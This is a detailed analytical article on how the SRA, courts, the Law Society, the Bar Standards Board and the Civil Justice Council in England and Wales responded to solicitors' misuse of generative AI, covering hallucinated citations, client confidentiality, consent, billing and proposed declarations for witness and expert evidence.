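As of early December 2026, the SRA and SDT seem to have published no decisions on the solicitors in the earlier cases. Amadigwe and Abid Hussain have waited longest, since the High Court referred them in June 2025. The Law Society Gazette reported that the SRA would investigate the two immigration lawyers, Mohammed and Rasheed. The AML Legal referrals date from April 2026. The SRA has also had reports about Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors since the spring, as LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) noted.

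Some investigations may have ended without a published decision, because the SRA can close a case without action or send a private letter of advice, and it would not normally publish either. It would not be surprising if others were taking longer than *Kumar*. The SDT heard that case less than five months after Kumar filed the false material because proceedings against him were already under way, he admitted the errors, and the SRA had all the documents. In the other cases, the SRA may have to find out who wrote what, who checked it and what they knew.

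The SRA will also have to decide whether to accuse anyone of dishonesty. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* noted that Judge Mullen leaned towards seeing the conduct of Lawyer A, the junior solicitor at Pinsent Masons, as careless, but the SRA is free to disagree. Rasheed's evidence about his brother and the missing spreadsheet entry could raise the same issue. If the SRA proved dishonesty, either lawyer would probably lose their career over the explanation they gave, even if the original mistake was only careless.

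## Did the regulator act too late, and did it say enough?

The Law Society welcomed the notice on the day the SRA published it. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, praised "the clarity the guidance provides" on AI, the courts and client confidentiality, according to New Law Journal's *SRA sounds warning over AI misuse as reports & investigations mount*. He added that the SRA would need to "continue providing the profession with swift and clear guidance". Dixon did not say the SRA had been slow, though he may have been politely asking it to move faster.

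Some lawyers complained that the SRA had acted too late. Cox collected their reactions for Legal Business on 25 August, under a headline that began "Shocked it has taken them so long". The law firm RPC had made the complaint more fully on 30 June, seven weeks before the notice. RPC wrote that solicitors had "largely been left to navigate this dangerous territory" without detailed guidance from the SRA, and that the little it had published was too thin to be of much use.

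Gateley, another law firm, was more favourable. In *The SRA's AI warning notice*, the firm called the timing "unsurprising" and said the notice "clarifies what responsible use looks like in practice".

The views of small firms and consumers are harder to find in this debate. Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*, Legal Futures' *SRA warns profession over AI misuse amidst investigations*, and reports in the New Law Journal and the Law Society Gazette all quoted Dixon and Aileen Armstrong, the SRA's executive director of strategy and policy. None of the four quoted a small firm or a consumer group, although small firms have the most trouble choosing AI tools and clients suffer when a solicitor uses them wrongly.

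### What the SRA had already published

The SRA was discussing chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT A 'Game Changer' For Lawyers, SRA Chief Warns* (Taddia, 2023) reported in March 2023 that the head of the SRA expected the technology to transform the profession. He suggested that lawyers would ignore it at their peril.

The SRA issued the warnings in November 2023, with its *Risk Outlook report* on AI. Legal Futures highlighted the message that lawyers "must not trust AI to judge its own accuracy". In the news release, the SRA reminded solicitors that they were still accountable to clients for work done with AI. Paul Philip, its chief executive at the time, said they should supervise AI as they would a more junior employee. The High Court made much the same comparison in *Ayinde* a year and a half later.

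RPC was unfair to say that the 2023 report "simply reviews how firms are using AI". According to the SRA's summary, the report covers inaccurate output and breaches of confidentiality, the two main concerns of the 2026 notice, and suggests governance, supervision and training to deal with them. But a busy solicitor could easily skip a report whose full title says it is about "the use of artificial intelligence in the legal market". The 2026 notice is harder to ignore because it is headed "Misuse of AI" and threatens disciplinary action.

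In June 2025, the High Court judges in *Ayinde* said that guidance alone was not enough and that further steps were urgent. They wanted the profession's leaders and regulators to take practical measures to make sure lawyers using AI complied with their duties.

That month, the SRA summarised the case in its newsletter feature *In the news*. It quoted the court's concern about "the adequacy of the training, supervision and regulation" of lawyers who appear in court, which was partly a criticism of the SRA itself. It also repeated the court's point that a solicitor remains accountable for work others do on their behalf. The SRA had alerted readers to the danger, but the news item gave little guidance on how a firm should change its practice.

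According to RPC, the SRA released its *Compliance tips for solicitors regarding the use of AI and technology* in February 2026. The tips open with questions about buying software: whether the firm has worked out what it needs, whether its existing technology could do the job, and whether it has spoken to someone who uses the product. These questions are sensible, but they aren't specific to AI and would apply equally to a new accounts package.

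RPC found the tips no better on the regulatory risks. The SRA told solicitors to "undertake due diligence" to ensure that AI platforms "have been designed so that you are not in breach". RPC called this goal "self-evident" and said the SRA gave little help in achieving it. The criticism is fair, because a solicitor who can already tell from a platform's design whether it complies with the Code has little need for the tip.

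The Bar Standards Board moved ahead of the SRA on 18 May 2026 by issuing detailed guidance on lawyers' use of AI. Taddia (2026), in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*, described the Board as the first major legal regulator in England and Wales to do so. On 12 June the SRA added two paragraphs on reviewing AI output to its supervision guidance.

The August notice went further than any of these. The SRA gave solicitors a four-part test for citations and a list of safeguards for client data, and it tied both to numbered rules. It also warned that anyone who disregarded the notice risked disciplinary action.

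### Did the delay do any harm?

The best argument for the SRA is that the relevant duties were already clear. Solicitors knew that they must not mislead a court long before ChatGPT was released. The High Court did not need a special rule about AI to refer Amadigwe and Hussain to the SRA in June 2025. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal did not need one either when it heard Kumar's case 19 days before the notice and decided that his misuse of AI alone justified striking him off. The solicitors in these cases generally said that they had not checked the citations or had not realised they were false, and did not claim to have thought that the rules allowed invented cases.

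But the SRA would have had no reason to publish a notice if clear duties were enough. It evidently thought in August 2026 that a reminder would help, and most of the reasons for one already existed in June 2025, when the High Court had just described two serious examples and said the problem was urgent. Over the following year or so, the SRA kept receiving reports of potential misuse, and Lee's tracker of UK cases, most of which involve people without lawyers, grew more than sixfold.

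Nobody can say how many of those incidents an earlier notice would have prevented. Samantha Poulton, the senior associate in the Pinsent Masons case, said she had not heard of hallucinations by spring 2026, more than two years after the SRA's first report and about nine months after *Ayinde*. A prominent warning in the summer of 2025 might have reached her, though she had missed the one in her own firm's AI policy.

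Kumar is a more discouraging example, because he relied on AI again the day after the SRA warned him personally. A notice to the whole profession would probably have had less effect on him.

These examples support the High Court's view that guidance by itself was not working. They also weaken the complaint that the SRA acted too late, because an earlier notice would have been another document of the kind the court considered insufficient. A bolder response might have been to require training on AI or to inspect a sample of firms' court documents for false citations, but the SRA announced neither in the notice. It might reply that it goes beyond guidance by bringing disciplinary cases, but the first of these was decided only in July 2026, and the SRA had started it over an unrelated conviction.

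Waiting gave the SRA better material. Three of the four court decisions on AI that it cites date from 2026, including the Upper Tribunal's remarks on confidentiality and the Pinsent Masons ruling. A notice based on *Ayinde* alone would have contained much less on confidentiality and mistakes at large firms. But the SRA could still have published a short notice in summer 2025 and expanded it later, as it did with its supervision guidance.

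The delay is harder to defend on confidentiality than on false citations. Any solicitor can see that citing a non-existent case is wrong, and can avoid it by looking the case up. It is much less obvious that a chatbot provider may train on a client's letter even when the solicitor pays for the account. Solicitors needed an explanation of how accounts differ, which the general duty to keep clients' affairs confidential does not provide.

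Sharing confidential information with a chatbot is also harder to undo than filing a false citation. A solicitor can withdraw the citation, apologise and pay the other side's costs, but may be unable to get back every copy of clients' letters pasted into a chatbot in the autumn of 2025. The SRA's notice refers to the "irreparable consequences" of sharing confidential information. If the SRA believed that, it should not have waited 14 months after *Ayinde* to list the safeguards it expected.

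### What the notice leaves firms to work out

As usual, the SRA does not prescribe how firms should meet its standards "in different circumstances". The notice therefore does not approve any AI tools, set out a checking procedure or require solicitors to disclose that they have used AI. By contrast, Beale & Co place RICS, the professional body for surveyors, at the "more prescriptive end of the spectrum" because it has had a mandatory standard on AI since March 2026.

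The SRA's reason for not approving tools is a good one. Providers change their subcontractors and data terms, as Microsoft and Anthropic did in 2026, so a list of approved products published in August could have been wrong within weeks. Firms would still have relied on it, and a solicitor whose client's information leaked could have said that the regulator had approved the product.

The same reasoning is much weaker for citations. Solicitors cite cases to courts in similar circumstances each time, and somebody can nearly always open the judgment and read the relevant passage. The SRA's four-part test describes a good citation but does not say how to check that a citation meets it. The SRA could have added that somebody should open every authority in a reliable database before the firm files the document. This would have ruled out asking the chatbot that supplied the cases whether they are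 real, without restricting anyone's choice of software.

Whether lawyers should tell a court that they have used AI is mainly a matter for the courts. RPC noted in June that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, had proposed a declaration for some lawyers and was consulting on whether new rules were needed. The SRA could reasonably wait for the result. It had less reason to stay silent on whether solicitors should tell their clients, because it is responsible for regulating that relationship. A client who doesn't know that a firm uses an outside AI provider cannot object to it or ask for more protection.

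The SRA's notice is arguably too definite in relying on the Upper Tribunal's remarks about ChatGPT without mentioning that some lawyers think they are wrong. RPC pointed this out four days after publication, and took it as a sign of how the SRA is likely to approach breaches. A large firm's privilege specialists will know about the dispute, but a sole practitioner who reads only the notice will not.

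### Why vagueness costs small firms more

A large firm can ask its own technology and data protection staff whether a tool has "appropriate" safeguards. The New Law Journal has reported that cost, complexity and a lack of technical staff prevent many small and high-street firms from using newer legal technology at all. Advice on AI can assume expertise that these firms lack. Roth, writing for the SRA, passed on a suggestion by Lisa McClory of the law firm CMS that firms should understand the architecture of their systems, which would be difficult for a practice with two solicitors and a receptionist.

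Suppose it takes 20 hours to read an AI provider's contracts, check the settings and write a policy for staff. That works out to six minutes per solicitor in a firm of 200, but ten hours each in a firm of two. If 1,000 two-solicitor firms study the same product separately, they spend 20,000 hours in total answering very similar questions.

The SRA could do some of this work once for everybody without approving any product. For example, it could publish a dated explanation of how personal and business accounts usually differ, with a short list of contract terms to look for. It already uses fictional case studies to explain effective supervision, and a similar one about a small firm choosing a chatbot would be more useful than another reminder to take appropriate care.

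Small firms can get some help. The notice gives details of the SRA's ethics helpline and of SRA Innovate, its programme for firms that want to use new technology. It also links to guidance from the Law Society, the Information Commissioner's Office and others. One link is to guidance that another regulator, the Bar Standards Board, wrote for barristers. Law firms have also published their own interpretations. JMW's *SRA AI warning notice* is subtitled "What solicitors and law firms need to do now", which many readers of the SRA's notice will have wanted to know.

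A firm that remains unsure may decide not to use AI. This avoids the risk of choosing a bad tool but gives up any savings. Worse, its staff may still quietly use free chatbots on their phones. The partners would then have neither a suitable contract nor any record of what staff had pasted in.

### How the SRA promotes AI

The SRA wants more firms to use AI. In September 2025, Aisling O'Connell of the SRA wrote about its research on small firms. Most used basic technology such as electronic signatures and cloud storage, but only 12% had tried generative AI, according to New Law Journal's *NLJ this week*. Lawyers told the researchers that they found the pricing confusing, worried about security and fitting new tools into existing systems, and were sceptical of products that changed so quickly. Many still thought technology was vital to cutting costs and widening access to justice.

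The figure is over a year old and probably too low now. It may have been too low even then, because a partner who says the firm has not tried generative AI may not know what the trainees are doing. Some lawyers, like Mohammed, may not notice that they are using it themselves. Apart from Pinsent Masons, the practices in the cases the SRA cites seem to have been fairly small. If few small firms have formally adopted AI but several have filed AI errors in court, informal use may be much of the problem.

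O'Connell said the SRA's Innovate programme was preparing impartial guidance, answers to common questions, case studies and events. In another edition of *In the news*, the SRA promoted a webinar on how firms could adopt generative AI "safely and responsibly". Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law* reports that the SRA plans to add more practical support to the programme in 2026/27.

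The SRA took its boldest step in 2025, when it authorised Garfield, a law firm built around an AI system. Garfield acts only for claimants. It charges £2 for a letter and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and replies to documents from the other side, the New Law Journal reported. Philip expected it to be "the first of many AI-driven law firms".

The SRA described several safeguards. Garfield's system cannot propose case law, and it takes each step only after the client approves. The firm supervises and monitors the system, with closer oversight of claims in the initial launch phase. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must have insurance.

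No other jurisdiction had yet followed the SRA in authorising AI-enabled law firms, according to the International Bar Association's *Future of law*. Sönke Lund, who chairs one of the association's working groups on AI, told the publication that regulators no longer assume the lawyer is an "irreplaceable human intermediary". That is true of the drafting at Garfield, but the SRA still requires human solicitors to answer for the result.

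On 8 June 2026, four days before it updated its supervision guidance, the SRA also announced that it had joined the government's Advisory AI Growth Lab. The lab lets selected organisations test and refine AI products with direct advice from regulators, and legal services are the first sector it covers. The SRA published its warning while the lab was still accepting applications, which closed on 27 September. The SRA's *Applications open for government's Advisory AI Growth Lab in legal services* states that participants must develop their products within existing regulatory requirements.

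### Do the two messages fit together?

In principle, the warning is consistent with the SRA's support for AI. The SRA encourages firms to use AI as long as they meet the same standards as before, and it applied this policy to Garfield. In a statement about the notice, Armstrong said that AI was "already benefiting consumers and legal professionals" but did not change professional standards.

A cautious solicitor may still reasonably feel under pressure both to use AI and to be wary of it. In 2023 the head of the SRA warned lawyers not to ignore chatbots, and the SRA now warns of disciplinary action against lawyers who misuse them. RPC also mentions a paper in which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts on new technology, suggested that lawyers might be negligent if they failed to use AI.

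Garfield offers part of an answer that the SRA's notice leaves out. Its system cannot suggest an invented case to a client because it cannot propose case law at all. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on a tired solicitor to spot the fake. An ordinary firm could copy it by letting staff use a secure AI tool to draft letters and summarise documents, but not to find legal authorities. The firm would lose some help with research, and somebody would still have to check the tool's work for other mistakes. But the rule would cost nothing to introduce, and a small firm could follow it much more easily than an instruction to manage risk proportionately.

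The SRA also gives some firms much more help than others. It said it had "worked closely" with Garfield to make sure the firm could meet its rules, and organisations in the Growth Lab can ask regulators about their products directly. A high-street firm that wants to buy a chatbot gets a helpline, some links and a warning that it must satisfy itself about the safeguards. Such a firm probably has less technical knowledge than the companies in the lab and needs the advice more. The SRA could narrow this gap by publishing the advice it gives in the lab, without the companies' commercial secrets.

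## What do the courts, the Law Society and other regulators add?

A solicitor who wants more detail than the SRA's notice gives can look to the Law Society, the senior judges, the Bar Standards Board and the Civil Justice Council. Their documents do not bind solicitors in the way the SRA's Code does, but they cover some matters the SRA left open, such as when to ask for a client's consent and what to tell a court.

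### The Law Society on consent and fees

The Law Society published its practice note, *Using artificial intelligence in legal practice*, on 21 October 2026. Like the SRA, it stresses that solicitors remain accountable for work that AI produces, as Rose (2026), in *Law Society*, reported. It goes further on what to tell clients, and its advice depends on how the firm uses AI:

- For internal administration, the firm may not need to tell clients or ask for their consent.
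- For work in the firm's own secure system, where nobody uses the data to train AI, the firm probably does not need informed consent but should be open about the use.
- If AI deals with clients or gives them information or advice, the firm should make sure they understand where it uses AI in their case.
- If the use could breach confidentiality, for instance by training a model on client information, the firm probably needs specific consent. It could ask for this in the letter that sets out its terms.

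In 2021 the Law Society's approach was simpler. Its principles for legal technology called for firms to ask clients for consent before deploying AI, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society*. That would be hard to follow now that search engines and office software have AI built in. The new advice depends more on what happens to the client's information, which is also what matters under the SRA's confidentiality rule.

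It is unclear what counts as a firm's "own" secure system. A business account with OpenAI has contractual protections, but the data is on OpenAI's computers and other companies may handle it. If the phrase covers only software that a firm runs itself, many small firms would need consent far more often.

The Law Society's practice note tells firms that charge by time to bill only for time they "actually and properly" spent. Suppose a research note used to take a solicitor five hours. With AI, the solicitor spends half an hour on prompts and two hours checking and rewriting the result. At £200 an hour, the bill should be £500, not £1,000. The practice note is only advice, but a firm that billed for five hours would be misleading the client, which paragraph 1.4 of the Code forbids.

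The firm in this example loses half its fee and still has to pay for the software. It may add a separate charge for AI, but only if it explains the charge clearly and the client agrees in advance. It can also charge for time spent verifying the output if the client care letter allows it.

The Law Society also responded to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view, published in July, that clients could sue professionals for negligently failing to use AI. It thought this would depend on whether a court, or a professional body in its rules or guidance, had suggested that a reasonable professional would have used AI in that situation. Neither the Law Society nor the SRA had issued such guidance, and the Law Society said none was planned. By the same reasoning, a client suing over unchecked AI output could cite the Law Society's suggestion to treat such output as sceptically as a trainee's work.

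### What judges may ask

The judges' guidance on AI is for judges, so it affects solicitors only indirectly. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), dated 8 October, replaced a version from April 2025. EIN, an immigration law website, reproduces a further version dated 31 October. The update expanded the material on hallucinations, biased training data and confidentiality, according to the Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The guidance had not been updated again a year later, when the senior judges published the Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement covers the courts' own use of AI, which is to support judges' decisions but not replace them.

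According to the passage on lawyers, those who use AI responsibly do not generally need to mention it, though this depends on the context. Until the profession is familiar with the technology, judges may sometimes need to remind individual lawyers of their duties and have them confirm that they independently verified any research or citations from a chatbot. A solicitor should therefore go to a hearing ready to explain who checked the authorities and how.

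Judges may be more direct with people who have no lawyer. If a document looks as though a chatbot helped write it, the judge can ask whether one did and what checks, if any, were made, and can tell the person that they are responsible for what they put before the court.

### The Bar Standards Board's guidance

The Bar Standards Board (2026) introduced its guidance for barristers on 18 May, partly in response to *Ayinde*. Like the SRA, the Board explains how existing duties apply to AI. Spencer West's *The BSB’s new AI guidance* (2026) lists these duties as competence, the client's best interests, honesty and integrity, confidentiality, the duty to the court and proper management of a practice. It also highlights the Board's view that barristers need some competence in AI even if they never use it. This is sensible because a barrister who avoids chatbots can still receive a false citation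 from a solicitor, a client or an opponent.

The Board is more specific about tools than the SRA. Legal Cheek's *Hands off ChatGPT* (2026) reports that free tools such as ChatGPT will generally be unsuitable for legal work and that barristers are personally responsible for any errors. Taddia reported that the Board also wants "absolute caution" with agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. The Law Society takes a milder position and says human oversight becomes more important as systems become more autonomous.

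The Bar Council, which represents barristers, has separate guidance called *Considerations when using ChatGPT and generative artificial intelligence*. It updated this in November 2025 to help barristers understand how these tools work and what can go wrong.

Solicitors have a practical reason to know what the Board expects, because they send barristers confidential papers and file the documents barristers draft. A solicitor who wants to avoid Amadigwe's position in *Ayinde* could ask the barrister at the start of a case which AI tools they use and who will check the authorities.

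### Which court documents would need a declaration?

The Civil Justice Council considered whether civil courts need their own rules on how lawyers use AI. Its working group, chaired by Sir Colin Birss, included one member from the Law Society and one from the Bar Council. In February 2026 the group published *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report with proposals for consultation. Under the proposals, lawyers would have to make a declaration mainly where AI had generated evidence. Using AI for spelling checks, transcription or formatting would not require one.

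The group proposed no declaration for statements of case, which set out each side's claim or defence, or for skeleton arguments. It thought it was enough that a named lawyer would take professional responsibility for each document. It also expected that lawyers would soon struggle to say when they had used AI, because it is becoming part of ordinary legal software. Requiring a declaration might then cause delay through arguments about what lawyers had to disclose. The group's members disagreed about whether AI in legal research software should concern them.

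The group also saw no pressing need for a declaration about disclosure, the stage at which each side searches its files for relevant documents. Lawyers have used software for this for years. The group had heard that the parties were cooperating, and it knew of no dispute that a court had needed to settle.

Witness statements are different because they are meant to be in the witness's own words. For trials, the group proposed that the lawyer declare that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" what the witness said. This would apply in the Business and Property Courts, which already have strict rules on trial witness statements, and in other civil courts. Statements used at earlier stages would need only the name of the responsible lawyer.

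Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe a criminal case later in the year that illustrated the danger. In *R v Gibson*, a police officer uploaded a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for a statement that would put the offence in a higher sentencing category. The officer told Copilot to aim for "the highest sentence" and to make a judge weep. The statement drew on things the victim had really said, and the damage came from what it emphasised, so a check for invented facts might have found nothing wrong. The Council's proposals would not have stopped the officer because they cover only civil cases.

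Experts would have to explain how they had used AI and name the tools, rather than declare that they had not used it. The group accepted that AI can properly contribute to an expert's work, provided the other side can examine what it did. It cited a survey of 525 expert witnesses, 20% of whom had used AI in that role. It also cited an American case, *Kohls v Ellison*, in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court misinformation. The group worried, too, that an expert who used AI without saying so could gain an unfair advantage over the other side's expert.

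### What the Council decided after the consultation

The consultation closed on 14 April, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*. The Bar Council told the working group that lawyers did not need new court rules on AI. After the group published an update, Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* reported that other respondents largely agreed about legal drafting, but were more worried that AI might reshape or embellish witnesses' evidence. The group noted that many of these risks were not new, and that courts already had some protection, such as cross-examination.

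The group published its final report in October, with 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It kept its main distinction between legal argument and evidence. Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in statements of case or skeleton arguments, and would have no general duty to name their tools. Carolino (2026), in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*, reported that the group also decided against requiring parties to ask the court's permission to use AI. In February it had thought a rule about such applications might help.

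In February, the lawyer was to make the declaration for witness statements. The witness would now make it, and the wording is wider. A witness of fact, meaning someone who describes what they saw or did, would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content. Lawyers who prepare and sign a statement themselves would be exempt unless they were giving evidence as a witness of fact. Experts would need a declaration if AI had generated or influenced the substance of their report, with enough detail for the court and the other side to test it.

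Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported concerns that "influenced" might cover even routine preparation and research. Suppose a firm's software records an interview with a witness and sorts the transcript into topics, and the solicitor drafts the statement from that summary. If the summary, and so the draft, leaves out a doubt the witness expressed, AI has arguably influenced the evidence, although every word came from the witness. The witness would have to sign the declaration, perhaps without knowing that the software existed. The group stressed that it cared about "the result of such use", not the tool, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). That helps a little, but somebody still has to compare the statement with the original recording, and the solicitor is better placed to do this than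 the witness.

None of this is law yet. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to draft a practice direction, which supplements the court rules. The direction would also bring together the courts' existing approach to accuracy and responsibility, and give guidance on penalties for misusing AI. Some judges may not wait for it, as So (2026) reported in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* that by early November a judge had already instructed expert witnesses to be open about AI use.

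### Disclosure or certification?

Some foreign courts have chosen differently. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires anyone who prepares a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. The judge can also order them to identify the parts that AI helped to prepare. In Pennsylvania, Magistrate Judge José Arteaga requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing in his cases to identify the parts AI helped to prepare, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they verified every citation.

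The Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, requires a statement in each affidavit or witness statement that AI did not generate its content. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but must then confirm in the document that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. Singapore's approach is closer to England's. The courts there allow lawyers to use AI without mentioning it at the outset, but may ask them to declare that they followed the courts' guidance.

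The Civil Justice Council took these examples from a "very brief look" at other countries and gave no evidence on whether the rules reduce false citations. Charlotin's database can't show whether they do, because it is a poor basis for comparing countries. A better test would compare the error rate in one judge's cases before and after such an order with the rate in a similar judge's cases where no order was made.

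The English cases suggest that certifying citations would work better than disclosing AI use. Disclosure depends on lawyers knowing that they used AI and admitting it. Mohammed, Forey, and Poulton and Cottee of Pinsent Masons all said that any AI text in their documents had got there without their knowledge. None of them could truthfully have signed a statement that they had checked every source, but if their accounts were true, all four could honestly have left an "AI used" box empty.

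Certification has drawbacks too. Lawyers may start to sign certificates without thinking, and it adds paperwork for those who always checked their cases. But a lawyer who certifies checks they never made has knowingly told the court something false, which is far more serious than an oversight.

England already has some certification. The Upper Tribunal's judicial review form includes it, and in *Elden v Revenue and Customs Commissioners* (2026) a tax tribunal imposed it on one party after finding inaccurate AI summaries of cases in a skeleton argument. Greenberg Traurig report that the party's next skeleton had to quote directly from the judgments and attach them in full. The party also had to confirm that it had checked each reference, case summary and statement of fact. These requirements go well beyond anything in the SRA's notice, and they would catch both invented cases and real ones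 that do not support the argument.

### Five questions compared

| Question | Position for a solicitor in England and Wales | A different approach |
|---|---|---|
| Must citations be checked? | Yes, under the SRA's rules and *Ayinde*; the Upper Tribunal also requires signed confirmation in judicial reviews | New South Wales: the author confirms this in the submissions if they used AI |
| Must AI use be disclosed? | To the court, not usually for legal argument, unless the judge asks; the Civil Justice Council wants declarations from witnesses and experts. To the client, often, on the Law Society's advice | Northern District of Texas: on the first page of the brief |
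| Is client consent needed? | Probably, if the use could breach confidentiality or train a model; probably not for a secure system, on the Law Society's advice | The Law Society's 2021 principles: ask before deploying AI |
| Which tools are allowed? | The SRA has no approved list; the firm must have suitable safeguards | Bar Standards Board: free tools are generally unsuitable for barristers |
| What is the penalty? | Courts can order costs or refer the lawyer; the SRA and SDT can discipline for breaking the rules. Ignoring the Law Society's advice carries no penalty in itself | Judge Arteaga: fines or referral for breaking his disclosure order |

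### Conflicts and gaps

The most awkward conflict is over consent. The SRA expects a client's consent to disclosure to be specific, while the Law Society thinks being open with the client is probably enough if the system is secure and does not train on the data. These positions are compatible if the firm runs the system itself and discloses nothing to an outsider, but harder to reconcile if a provider's staff may read flagged documents. A firm that follows the Law Society's advice has a respectable argument, but the SRA and the SDT decide whether it broke the Code. It is safer to name the provider in the client care letter and explain what it does with the data.

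Advice on tools also varies. The SRA warns that even paid tools may be unsafe, while the Bar Standards Board's warning about free tools could leave a barrister thinking that a paid personal subscription solves the problem. The Law Society of Northern Ireland's *Artificial Intelligence* is stricter than either, because it tells solicitors to keep confidential information out of any AI that their firm does not directly manage. Read literally, that could rule out many business accounts that the SRA would accept. A firm with offices in London and Belfast may find it simplest to apply the Northern Irish rule in both.

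The Civil Justice Council wants the legal regulators to explore joint guidance, which could remove some of these differences. Such guidance would not help with criminal cases like *Gibson*, where neither the SRA nor the Bar Standards Board regulates the police officer.

The biggest gap concerns people without lawyers, who account for most of the entries in Lee's tracker. The remit of the Council's working group did not cover them, but the group recommended urgent work on guidance. A solicitor whose opponent has no lawyer may spend hours looking for invented cases, and cannot recover the cost through a wasted costs order because those can be made only against lawyers.

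Some tribunals have started giving their own advice. In *Zzaman* (2025), another tax case, the tribunal suggested that people without lawyers tell the AI tool not to answer if it is uncertain, ask it for specific paragraphs of each authority, and ask about weaknesses in their case. Chen and colleagues found that telling a model to admit uncertainty has limited value. Asking for paragraph numbers is more useful, if the person then reads those paragraphs in the judgment.
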